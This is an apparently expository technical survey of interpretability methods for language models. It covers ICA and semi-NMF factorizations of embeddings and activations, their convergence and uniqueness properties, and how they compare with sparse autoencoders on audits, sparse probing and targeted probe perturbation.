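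Components that depend strongly on each other tend to be related in meaning. For each of 100 components, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether the top words were closer in meaning to those of the component most dependent on it or to those of a component with low dependence. The model chose the most dependent component 69% of the time and the other 27%.

The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to these embeddings. Topics in real text overlap, so the components are probably not independent. The evidence for ICA here comes from the tests of its axes, such as the intruder scores and the matches across languages.

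### Token embeddings of current language models

Liu and Han applied ICA to the embedding tables of three language models. In Qwen 3.5 2B Base, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, they examined the five strongest components of some words from familiar analogies. "King" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has one for women and one for the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K.

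The formula king − man + woman ≈ queen represents the relationship between "man" and "woman" as a single difference vector, which mixes gender with spelling and anything else that distinguishes the words. ICA separates these parts. The component for women is among the strongest for "queen" and "actress", but the strongest components for "king" and "actor" don't include one for men, although "father" does have one.

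The researchers chose these examples and labeled them by hand. Their random sample of 150 components from all layers included only five from embedding tables. Four of those had clear labels ("kick", smiley emoji, "where" and "sort"). The fifth had no clear label and was nearly Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of only 0.2.

### Why embeddings suit ICA

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that directions in word embeddings are easier to link to concepts because each vector belongs to a single token. A component's top examples are therefore a list of words. For an activation deep inside a model, a coefficient may be high because of something many words earlier, which makes components harder to label and fit.

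Most words are also near zero on a typical ICA axis, while a small group with related meanings is far from zero. In all seven languages that Yamagiwa and colleagues studied, every ICA axis had positive excess kurtosis. The median was 30 in English and 12 in Chinese, the lowest of the seven.

The remaining choice is how much weight to give each word. An embedding table contains "the" and a rare surname once each, although "the" is far more common in text. Yamagiwa and colleagues sampled words in proportion to their frequency, or to its 3/4 power, and found that both worked better than weights that flattened the differences further. Even with frequency weighting, PCA's leading axes mostly tracked word frequency, while ICA's showed no strong frequency bias.

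### Readable axes may not be units of computation

None of these results shows that a model computes with the ICA axes, and there is good reason to doubt that word2vec does. Elhage and colleagues argued that an invertible change of coordinates in word embeddings makes no difference if the model's other weights undo it. Word2vec therefore has no preferred axes, even though some are readable. The spikes describe how words are distributed in the space, and that distribution comes from patterns in the text.

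Agreement between models doesn't settle the question either, because models trained on similar text will learn similar patterns. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models and found that even their original coordinates matched one another better than randomly rotated axes did, though far less well than the best possible alignment.

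Unlike word2vec, a transformer applies nonlinear functions to its embeddings in later layers, so it could process some directions differently from others. Lists of top words can't show whether it does. Testing this would require changing a token's coefficient on one axis, such as royalty for "queen", and checking whether the model's predictions change as the label suggests.

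## Fitting ICA to contextual activations

Unlike word embeddings, residual stream activations vary with context, and a few of them are enormous. FastICA often fails to converge on such data. Cunningham and colleagues ran it as a baseline in 2023, but without a GPU. A co-author explained in the discussion of their forum post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, that this limited ICA to about a million examples, 10 to 50 times fewer than the SAEs were trained on. In June 2026, Liu and Han published a GPU version of FastICA with several changes to make it converge, and applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

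### Getting FastICA to converge

After each iteration, FastICA compares every component's direction with its previous one. It stops when every direction has turned by less than a set threshold, which is about 0.8 degrees for Liu and Han. This rule is harder to satisfy with more components. If each of GPT-2 Small's 768 components independently had a 99.5% chance of converging within the iteration limit, all of them would converge only about 2% of the time.

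Very large activations also make ICA harder to fit. In the FastICA update, tanh keeps each token's score between −1 and 1, but the update then multiplies that score by the whitened activation, which has no upper limit. A few tokens far from the rest can therefore strongly affect many components at once. Liu and Han reduce this effect by dividing each activation by its length before centring and whitening, but ICA then can't find anything the model stores only in the length.

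They also relaxed the stopping rule. When the iterations run out, they accept the fit if at least 95% of the components have converged. For GPT-2 Small, that allows up to 38 unconverged components, which they keep but flag. If a layer still fails, they refit it with half as many components, and keep halving down to a minimum of 16. Because ICA normally keeps the leading principal components, each halving discards the directions with the least variance.

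The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any halving.

| Activations used | Raw, all must settle | Normalized, all must settle | Raw, 95% must settle | Normalized, 95% must settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. But with 100,000 activations, normalization did not change the number of accepted layers, so it helps less consistently than the bottom row suggests.

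In the top row, nine layers converged with only 1,000 activations, barely more than the 768 dimensions and too few to estimate that many directions reliably. Convergence means only that the fit has stopped changing, so another sample of text might still give different components.

Gemma 2 2B probably needed a lot of halving. Liu and Han later drew 47 components at random from its residual stream, and none was numbered above 890, whereas the numbers in a full fit would go up to 2,303.

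### Reading vectors and writing vectors

Liu and Han call the vectors that ICA uses to compute scores the reading map, and the vectors it uses to rebuild activations the writing map. If K is the whitening matrix and W is the rotation that ICA finds, the reading map is

R = WK

and the writing map is the pseudoinverse of R. With as many components as dimensions, this is the ordinary inverse.

The earlier example of two sources, with directions (2, 0) and (1, 1), shows why the maps differ. An activation with coefficients s₁ and s₂ is (2s₁ + s₂, s₂). To recover s₁, we subtract the second coordinate from the first and halve the result, which is the same as taking the dot product with (0.5, −0.5). This reading vector is 45 degrees away from the writing vector, (2, 0), because it has to be perpendicular to (1, 1). Otherwise, the score would also depend on s₂. A component's two vectors point the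 same way only if its writing vector is perpendicular to the writing vectors of all the other components.

In general, the writing vector equals the covariance matrix times the reading vector. It gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, while the reading vector gives more weight to directions in which they vary little. Detecting a pattern requires the reading vector, and editing an activation requires the writing vector. An edit also has to restore the activation's original length, because ICA was fitted to normalized vectors.

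### What kurtosis favours

Liu and Han projected a million normalized activations per layer onto random directions, SAE decoder directions and ICA reading vectors. In all three models, the random projections were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had more excess kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the most. On the ICA Lens website, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, they write slightly more cautiously that ICA "typically" exceeds the SAE directions.

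ICA's lead is expected because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also uses reading vectors for ICA but writing vectors (decoder directions) for the SAE. This probably lowers the SAE figures, since decoder directions can't cancel interference from other components as reading vectors can. The gap between SAE and random directions is more informative because SAE training doesn't target kurtosis, although it does favor rarely active latents, which tend to have heavy tails.

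High kurtosis isn't the same thing as importance to the model. Suppose a feature is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on for a fraction p of tokens. Its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

A word that makes up 0.3% of tokens would have an excess kurtosis of 328, and a topic covering 5% of tokens would have an excess kurtosis of 15. At about 21% the value is zero, so kurtosis can't distinguish the feature from Gaussian noise. ICA Lens uses log cosh instead of kurtosis, but that also favours heavy tails.

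Very rare features are hard to find because other features interfere with them. If that interference is roughly Gaussian and a feature is ten times as strong as the interference's standard deviation, the excess kurtosis is about 24 when the feature is on for 1% of tokens, 8 at 0.1% and only 1 at 0.01%. ICA is therefore best suited to features that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

### How much context a component needs

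To test whether ICA finds anything beyond single words, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), the average number of tokens needed to activate a component. For each component, they took its strongest examples, typically around 20. They then ran the model on only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11, stopping when the component was again among the 15 strongest at that token and had the same sign as before.

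Most components in early layers had an ERF near 1, and later layers had more components that needed longer context. But every depth had a mixture, and the components with the largest ERFs were often most common in the middle layers.

The more non-Gaussian components tended to need less context. The rank correlation between ERF and excess kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50, depending on the model. Among the Gemma components that annotators later labelled with high confidence, the median excess kurtosis was about 42 for those with an ERF of 1 and about 8 for those with an ERF of at least 4. One exception was a layer-25 component for citation markers, which needed 7.5 tokens on average and had an excess kurtosis of 94.

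Liu and Han use this to explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents with higher kurtosis got better automated interpretability scores. If a component responds to one word, its top examples all contain that word, so the pattern is easy to see. A component that depends on something 30 words earlier may be just as meaningful, but a list of top tokens won't show it. Selecting for high kurtosis therefore partly selects for patterns that are easy to label.

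### An audit of 150 components

Expert annotators labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each model. For each component, they read the top examples, proposed a label, wrote prompts that should and shouldn't activate it, and revised the label until it fitted. One component of GPT-2 Small, labelled "after", scored −22.7 at that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced it. Another, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 in a sentence about fighting a dragon and 0.2 in a similar sentence about leaving before dinner.

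The annotators labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts, judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported, and rejected none. This expert could see the original labels, so the second audit was not blind. It could still have exposed wrong labels, because the scores came from running the model on new text.

The main weakness is that neither SAE latents nor random directions went through the same audit, so the 142 labels don't show that ICA components are easier to interpret than SAE latents. Interpretability tests can give high scores even to directions that mean little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin replaced a Gemma Scope SAE's weights with random ones at the same L0, and the automated interpretability score fell only from 0.79 to 0.69. The human audit was more demanding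 than that test, but nobody knows how many random directions would have passed it.

The sample also excluded components that had not converged. The annotators labelled only the side of each component that contained its strongest example, and the opposite side may have a different meaning or none.

Excess kurtosis seems to be a simple filter for components that are hard to label, so anyone browsing an ICA fit could reasonably skip the nearly Gaussian ones at first. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis below 1.5. The annotators found no clear label for six of these, labelled three with low confidence, and labelled one with high confidence.

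Of the 143 components that the annotators assigned to a type, 98 responded to local patterns, meaning a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as an initial letter. Another 20 responded to sentence-level patterns, and 25 tracked things like genre, position in the document or repetition of earlier text. One component in Gemma 2 2B responded when the text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

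### Four occurrences of "bank"

Liu and Han also looked at how components combine on a single token. They wrote a short paragraph that uses "bank" twice to mean a financial institution and twice to mean a riverbank, and listed the five strongest components in GPT-2 Small at each occurrence.

In the embedding table, all four lists are identical, led by a component for banks and mortgages. In the residual stream, the lists differ. The first "bank", in "Maya stopped at the bank", has components for finance and organizations, but also for position near the start of a document and for following "the". The second "bank" follows "sitting on the grassy", and its components include water in layer 8 and crouching or sitting in layer 10, though no component is labeled simply "river bank".

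The last occurrence refers to a river bank but has components for finance and investment. This is because GPT-2 can only use text to the left, where a bank with counters and vaults has just appeared. The words that settle the meaning, "of earth holding the river", come afterwards.

Individual components can also stay active across several words. A finance component in layer 6 was near zero throughout a sentence about a library, but was active on "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" in the sentence about Maya. On the same sentence, the strongest SAE latents mostly peaked at one token or a short span. ICA traces look smoother whatever the components represent, because ICA has no threshold that sets small scores to zero. The example is also hand-picked, and several of its strongest components have no label.

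### Sparse probing

Labels don't show whether a few components are enough to detect a concept, so Liu and Han used two tests from *SAEBench*. Sparse probing starts with two labelled groups of texts, such as world news and other news. It averages each latent's activity over each text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups, and trains a linear classifier on those k alone. High accuracy at small k means a few latents are enough to detect the concept.

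ICA scores can have either sign, so Liu and Han gave each component two non-negative coefficients, one for its positive side and one for its negative side. ICA was competitive with public SAEs when results were averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, another dictionary method that needs little training. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat Matryoshka SAEs restricted to a small part of their dictionary. The comparison favors SAEs, because a dictionary with 16,384 latents is more likely to contain a good match than a few thousand ICA sides.

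Sparse probing did fairly well in Chanin's tests, where SAEs with more accurate dictionaries generally scored higher on synthetic activations with known features. However, even a random replacement for an SAE can score high. With five latents, a Gemma Scope SAE reached an accuracy of 0.858 and its random replacement 0.744. When Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder directions among its latents, the score barely changed, to 0.857. The test uses only the encoder, or for ICA only the reading map, so good probing results don't show whether the writing vectors are useful for editing.

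### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) does use the writing map. The researcher trains a separate classifier for each class, finds the N latents most closely associated with one class, sets them to zero and rebuilds the activations. If the classifier for that class loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, the score is the difference, 0.17. A high score means that a few latents encode the class and that removing them has little effect on the other classifiers.

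ICA scored higher than the public SAEs at small and medium values of N in all three models. At large N, the SAEs matched and sometimes exceeded ICA's scores. Zeroing 500 latents affects only 3% of a 16,384-latent SAE. For ICA on Gemma 2 2B, zeroing 500 sides affects at least 11% of them, so damage to the other classes is hard to avoid.

The same difference in size may explain part of ICA's early lead. When fewer directions represent an activation, each tends to account for more of it, so removing N ICA sides may change the activation more than removing N SAE latents.

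There are also doubts about the metric itself. Chanin ran TPP five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is likely to be real. He also compared TPP scores with the true accuracy of the dictionaries in 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data.

| Latents set to zero | Average TPP score | Difference needed between two runs | Rank correlation with dictionary accuracy |
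| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 0.086 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

At N = 10, the difference needed is larger than the average score, and the score is unrelated to dictionary accuracy. Larger values of N look better in the table, but in all four SAEs that Chanin followed through training on Gemma 2 2B, TPP fell as training continued whenever N was 50 or more. At every N in the table, SAEs whose latents were active at the right times tended to score lower. Chanin recommends not using the metric.

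TPP scores contain some signal. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, the average score at N = 10 fell from 0.046 to 0.004, though the first figure had a standard deviation of 0.029. TPP may be able to detect a badly broken dictionary but not to rank two good ones. Liu and Han cite Chanin's paper and advise against relying on TPP alone. Their sparse probing result is better evidence for ICA, even though it shows ICA roughly level while TPP shows it ahead.

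### Overlap with SAE latents

If ICA and SAEs find the same directions, ICA is mainly a way to find some of them with less compute. Liu and Han compared each ICA writing vector with every decoder direction of a public SAE for the same layer and recorded the highest absolute cosine similarity. Most components had a moderate match. In the audited sample, the median was about 0.43, and the highest value in each model was between 0.68 and 0.75.

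Because there are so many SAE latents, even a random direction will have a best match well above zero. In theory, that match would be about 0.15 among 32,768 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, and about 0.09 among 16,384 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304. The real chance level is probably higher, because writing vectors and decoder directions both tend towards high-variance directions. The median match still looks well above chance, but the lowest matches, at 0.08 to 0.10, do not. In those cases, the nearest SAE latent was inactive on the component's top example.

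A close match between an ICA component and an SAE latent can help correct a label. Annotators labelled one Gemma component "female-centered narrative". It had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with a latent that Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents, labelled as positive affirmations and encouragement. The latent's activation was 99.5 for a sentence about a woman's enthusiasm for books and travel, 77 for the same sentence about a man, and about 41 for a sentence about a man who liked cars and football. The ICA label fits better, although neither label covers everything the latent responds to.

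### The limit on components and the cost of a fit

ICA can find at most 2,304 components in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, while the smallest Gemma Scope SAE for this model in *SAEBench* has about 16,000 latents and the largest about a million. In the *Future projects* section of ICA Lens, Liu and Han suggest getting around this limit by fitting ICA separately to different kinds of text and comparing the results, since each might expose different directions. That could produce more components but wouldn't provide a single sparse code for an activation.

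ICA's clearest advantage over SAEs is that it needs less compute and storage. Liu and Han contrast it with Gemma Scope, which required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations and more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Those totals cover hundreds of SAEs, many of them for larger models, so they greatly overstate the saving for someone who needs only one layer.

Chanin reports that training one SAE with 32,768 latents on 1.5 billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU. Liu and Han don't report how long ICA took, but it can be estimated. Each FastICA iteration multiplies the million-row matrix by a roughly 2,304 × 2,304 matrix twice, which takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations. Fifty iterations take about 10¹⁵ operations, or minutes on the same GPU, while training the SAE takes more than a thousand times as many. Failed attempts and longer runs add to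 ICA's total, but it would still need far less compute.

The saving matters most for a new model or an unusual kind of text, where no SAE exists yet. It matters less for Gemma 2 2B, because anyone can download a trained SAE. Memory can be a problem for ICA. Liu and Han's program holds all the activations in memory at once, which they describe as a limitation for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

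Liu and Han have since released more fits, including one for Qwen 3.5 9B. These extend the method to another model but aren't independent replications. The newer ICA Lens release for Gemma 2 2B has the full 2,304 components in all 26 layers, with exactly 50 iterations per layer. The GPT-2 Small release uses about 5.5 million activations and exactly 20 iterations per layer, whereas the earlier fits averaged more than 200. The counts of 50 and 20 look like fixed limits, and neither release reports how many components converged. It would be sensible to run more iterations and check whether a component changes before relying on it.

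## What non-negative coefficients add, and what they leave undetermined

Components that can be added but not subtracted tend to correspond to parts of the data. NMF became popular in 1999 because it split photographs of faces into pieces such as noses and mouths, while PCA returned distorted whole faces. But much of this effect comes from NMF also requiring the directions to be non-negative. Semi-NMF, the version that suits most language model activations, doesn't have this requirement.

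### Two parts and three data points

Take two parts, A = (1, 1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 1, 1), and the three data points A, B and A + B. Ideally, a method would return A and B.

PCA without centring returns the sum A + B first and the difference A − B second. Centring the data reverses their order. The two directions reconstruct the data exactly, but neither is one of the parts, A or B, and B is expressed as half the sum minus half the difference.

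NMF with two components has to return A and B, up to scale. Nothing can cancel in NMF, and A has zeros in its last two coordinates, so any direction that contributes to A must have zeros there too. Likewise, any direction that contributes to B must have zeros in its first two coordinates. No direction can contribute to both points, so one must be a multiple of A and the other a multiple of B.

Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the directions, so A and B are no longer the only answer. For example, A − 0.5B and B − 0.5A also fit all three points exactly. The table shows the coefficients.

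| Data point | PCA (A + B, A − B) | NMF (A, B) | Semi-NMF (A − 0.5B, B − 0.5A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| B | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.67, 1.33 |
| A + B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Any number between 0 and 1 works in place of 0.5, so there are infinitely many exact solutions.

### What sparsity adds

The skewed directions require two non-zero coefficients for every point, six in total, while A and B require only four. No other pair of directions can represent the points with four non-zero coefficients that are all non-negative, so minimizing the number of non-zero coefficients recovers A and B. An L1 penalty on the sum of the coefficients also selects A and B if the directions have length 1.

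If coefficients can be negative, sparsity alone doesn't favor the directions A and B over A and A + B. Either pair can represent the inputs A, B and A + B with four nonzero coefficients in total, because B = (A + B) − A.

The solution also depends on the number of components. With three components, the sparsest solution gives A + B its own direction, so each point needs only one coefficient. In both SAEs and semi-NMF, a large sparse dictionary can therefore turn a common combination of features into a separate component.

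Another way to recover the parts is to limit the number of non-zero entries in each direction. This would favour A and B, because A has two non-zero entries and A − 0.5B has four. Such a limit makes sense only if the individual coordinates are meaningful, as neurons may be.

### When NMF has only one answer

Donoho and Stodden explained the general pattern geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). All the non-negative combinations of a set of directions form a cone with its tip at zero, and the fit is exact if the cone contains every data point. A slightly wider cone also contains every point, so requiring only that the coefficients be non-negative, as semi-NMF does, can't determine the directions.

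NMF also requires the cone to stay in the region where every coordinate is zero or positive. There may be no room for a wider cone if the data reach the edges of that region, but there is always some room if every entry in the data is above zero. Suppose the three points were A + 0.5B, 0.5A + B and A + B. NMF could still use either A and B or the first two data points as its directions.

Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF has a unique solution, apart from order and scale, for images built from parts that can each take several positions. They need three conditions:

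- Every image is a sum of non-negative parts with non-negative coefficients.
- Each part in each position has a pixel that only it lights up. This is called separability.
- The dataset contains every combination of positions.

"When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?" tests NMF on 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but ghosts of the torso appeared in several of the limb components. The torso is in every image, which violates the conditions that guarantee a correct decomposition.

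In *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025) found that the division of the torso among the limbs depended on the random starting point. They also point out that the known conditions for uniqueness can fail after a small change to the data. But they found that the components were stable against weak noise and different starting points when the number of components was close to a value they could estimate from the data. For one large set of face photographs, that value was 30.

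Language model activations probably don't meet the conditions. Anything present at nearly every token, such as the average activation, would behave like the torso, and no text contains every combination of features.

Barez and colleagues define separability differently, as each feature appearing in at least one nearly pure example. Pure examples help if the method must choose its directions from the data points, but they aren't sufficient without that rule. In the example of the three blended points, A + 0.5B and 0.5A + B are both in the data, yet A and B fit equally well. A pure example is also hard to imagine in a residual stream, where one vector may carry the current word, its position and its grammatical role.

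### Activations with negative entries

NMF can't reproduce negative numbers, which are common in the residual stream and also occur in most models' MLP activations. GPT-2 and BERT use GELU in their MLPs, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can fall to about −0.17. Many newer models multiply each neuron's value by a second number that can have either sign, so their negative values can be large.

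The simplest fix is to replace negative values with zero. This does little harm after a GELU but a lot in the residual stream, because clipping a sum of features can give a different result from adding the clipped features. Suppose two features have the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which clipping turns into (2, 0) and (0, 2). When both features are active, the activation is (1, 1), which clipping doesn't change, so each feature appears to be at half strength. A feature with the direction (−1, −1) would disappear.

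Splitting each coordinate into its positive part and the size of its negative part keeps all the information. With the positive parts listed first, the features (2, −1) and (−1, 2) become (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0). But the sum of the original features, (1, 1), becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). NMF can't build this from the two split features, because using either one would put a positive number where there should be a zero, so it would need a third component to represent the combination.

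Adding a constant to every entry until none is negative isn't a good solution either. When Ding, Li and Jordan tried this in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2008), semi-NMF's accuracy at sorting a standard dataset of waveforms into known classes fell from 59% to 50%. Shifting the data also moves nearly all of it away from the edges, where NMF needs data for a unique answer.

A more basic problem is that NMF depends on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream. Rotating them changes which entries are negative and therefore what NMF finds. Semi-NMF doesn't have this problem, because rotating the data rotates the best directions with it and leaves the coefficients unchanged. NMF's dependence on the axes is easier to defend for MLP neurons, whose axes have a special role, but their activations still include negative values. *Constructing Interpretable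 Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses semi-NMF for that reason.

### Fitting semi-NMF

Semi-NMF looks for the Z and D that minimize ‖X − ZD‖² with no negative entries in Z. Ding and colleagues alternate between two updates. With the coefficients fixed, the best directions come from ordinary least squares:

D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

With the directions fixed, each coefficient is multiplied by a non-negative number:

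Z ← Z × √( ([XDᵀ]⁺ + Z[DDᵀ]⁻) / ([XDᵀ]⁻ + Z[DDᵀ]⁺) )

The multiplication, division and square root act on each entry separately. [M]⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and sets the rest to zero, while [M]⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. XDᵀ holds the dot product of every activation with every direction, and a large positive product raises the corresponding coefficient. DDᵀ measures how much the directions overlap, and it lowers a coefficient if the directions already in use account for the activation.

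In the two-part example, suppose the point is A, the directions are fixed at A and B, and both coefficients start at 0.5. The coefficient on A rises to 0.71, then 0.84, then 0.92, and approaches 1. The coefficient on B drops to zero at once because A and B have a dot product of zero.

Neither update can increase the error, and Ding and colleagues report that about 100 rounds are usually enough. The result is only a local minimum, so it depends on where the fit starts. They start from the solution given by k-means, a clustering method that assigns each data point to the nearest of k centres. K-means is a factorization of this kind in which each row of Z contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They add 0.2 to every entry of Z before the first update, because a coefficient that starts at zero would stay at zero.

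In their test on a small example matrix, requiring non-negative coefficients barely worsened the fit. With two components, semi-NMF had an error of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the best unrestricted factorization. On seven real datasets, between 82% and 99.9% of the semi-NMF coefficients were non-zero, even with very small ones counted as zero. These fits had at most 20 components, but they show that a non-negative code needn't be sparse.

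The error barely rises because, in a k-dimensional space, k + 1 well-chosen directions can reach every point with non-negative coefficients. In a plane, for example, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough. Semi-NMF with k + 1 components can therefore always match the error of uncentred PCA with k. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 769 directions would be enough to rebuild every possible activation exactly, whatever the model represents. This means we can't use squared error to identify the right directions in a dictionary of that size or larger.

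In the earlier example of three features in a plane, semi-NMF could return the three true directions, but it could just as well return all three rotated by 30 degrees. The rotated directions need two coefficients for each active feature instead of one.

Ding and colleagues also proposed convex NMF, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of data points. In the two-part example, this method would return A and B, because A − 0.5B is not a weighted average of A, B and A + B. In four artificial datasets with three clusters each, the convex NMF directions almost always lay inside the clusters, while the semi-NMF directions tended to lie far from the cluster centres. The restriction raised the error on the small example matrix from 0.279 to 0.309. It also made the codes sparser, with 49% to 64% of the coefficients non-zero on the real datasets.

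### The same constraint in a sparse autoencoder

The ReLU in an SAE's encoder makes its code non-negative too. Without a limit on active latents, an SAE could therefore learn skewed directions about as freely as semi-NMF. An SAE favours directions that need few coefficients because of its L1 penalty or TopK rule.

Semi-NMF also has no encoder for new text, so it gives coefficients only for the activations used in the fit. Getting coefficients for a new activation x requires keeping D fixed and finding the non-negative z that minimizes ‖x − zD‖², for example by repeating the coefficient update. The best z is unique if the directions are linearly independent, but it may not be if there are more directions than dimensions. For example, three directions of equal length, 120 degrees apart in a plane, sum to zero, so the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) give the same activation.

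Solving for each code separately also has advantages. Barez and colleagues write that older dictionary learning methods, which work this way too, still find better dictionaries than SAEs in some cases.

Storage is one reason semi-NMF dictionaries are usually much smaller than those of SAEs. The updates above require storing all of Z, which would take about 65 gigabytes for a million tokens and 16,384 components at 32-bit precision. SAE training computes the codes for one batch of activations at a time and discards them after updating the weights.

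### Hot and cold

A non-negative code needs two directions to represent opposites where PCA needs one, as in the earlier example of points to the left and right of zero. Suppose a model represents temperature along one direction h, with hot at h, cold at −h and lukewarm at zero. Semi-NMF and SAEs then use h for hot and −h for cold.

Separate directions are easier to label. They also help if the two ends of an axis are unrelated, like the pairs of features that Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored in opposite directions. But if the ends are opposites, such as hot and cold, they become two items in a long list, and someone would have to compare their directions to see that they form one scale.

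The factorization also depends on where zero is. Suppose every activation contains a constant vector c, so that hot is c + h, cold is c − h and lukewarm is c. Semi-NMF can use the hot and cold activations as its two directions, which gives lukewarm a coefficient of 0.5 on both. Someone reading those coefficients would conclude that the text is about hot and cold at once. Subtracting c before the fit prevents this, and the average activation is the usual estimate of c. SAEs can learn such a constant vector during training.

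Changing a model's behavior with a one-sided component also takes more care. Setting the coefficient for hot to zero gives lukewarm, so getting cold requires adding the cold direction or subtracting the hot one. The right sign isn't always obvious in advance, so Shafran and colleagues test every semi-NMF component in both directions, since some may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. SAEs have a related problem with a vector that points from cold to hot, because their codes can't represent the negative amount of cold in it.

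### Early uses on transformers

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied non-negative coefficients to transformer activations two years before the first SAE papers on language models. It decomposed the activations of BERT, a 12-layer model with 768 dimensions, using directions whose entries could be positive or negative and an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Barez and colleagues call this similar to semi-NMF, but the penalty and the overcomplete dictionary make it closer to an SAE without an encoder.

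Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all the layers, reasoning that each layer adds to the output of earlier ones. For each batch of 200 activations, they found the codes with an iterative solver and then adjusted the dictionary directions slightly. They gave common words less weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. Training took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one consumer graphics card.

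One component responded to the word "left". At the input it did not distinguish between the word's senses, but by layer 4 it was much more active when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier that used only this component's coefficient identified the verbs with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. The comparison is biased toward the component because the researchers picked it for this word, while the tagger has to handle every word.

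Other components followed patterns no one had thought to look for. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Of its 200 strongest examples in each layer, none fitted this pattern in layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

The researchers tested a component that responds to strings of adjectives by rewriting its top example, a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs".

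| Change to the sentence | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Neutral adjectives | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

The component stayed active when praise turned into criticism, so it wasn't just detecting praise. Its lower value for neutral adjectives suggests that it also tracked how opinionated the text was. These are selected examples, and Yun and colleagues compared their components only with BERT's original coordinates, not with PCA or random directions. They also didn't change the activations to see whether the model's output changed.

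Alammar (2021) released *Ecco*, a software library that applies NMF to MLP activations. It was designed for looking at one passage at a time. Alammar split the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* into ten components. One was most active on pronouns, and others were most active at the beginning, middle or end of the text.

Ecco's *NMF* code replaces negative activations with zero. According to a comment in the code, GPT-2's GELU produces only small negative values. The fit starts from random values but always uses the same random seed, so running it twice on the same passage gives the same components, even if other starting values would give different ones.

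## Semi-NMF of MLP activations, tested against sparse autoencoders

Ecco factorized one passage at a time and left readers to judge the components by eye. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) tested semi-NMF against SAEs in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, later renamed *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They fitted semi-NMF to the MLP activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then checked whether the components could detect concepts and steer the models' output.

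The main result is that semi-NMF components steer the model better than SAE features. This was shown for about 100 components fitted to a very small collection of text, and several choices in the comparison probably favoured semi-NMF.

### Components made of a few neurons

If texts about the same concept tend to activate the same neurons, factorizing the neuron values should find that group.

The training text was tiny. Shafran and colleagues picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. Those 200 sentences probably contain a few thousand tokens, while each activation has 9,216 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper has neurons as rows and tokens as columns, and uses Z for the directions instead of the coefficients.)

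They fitted 100, 200, 300 or 400 components to each layer by repeating three steps:

1. With the coefficients fixed, find the best directions by least squares.
2. In each direction, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. With the directions fixed, apply Ding and colleagues' multiplicative update to the coefficients.

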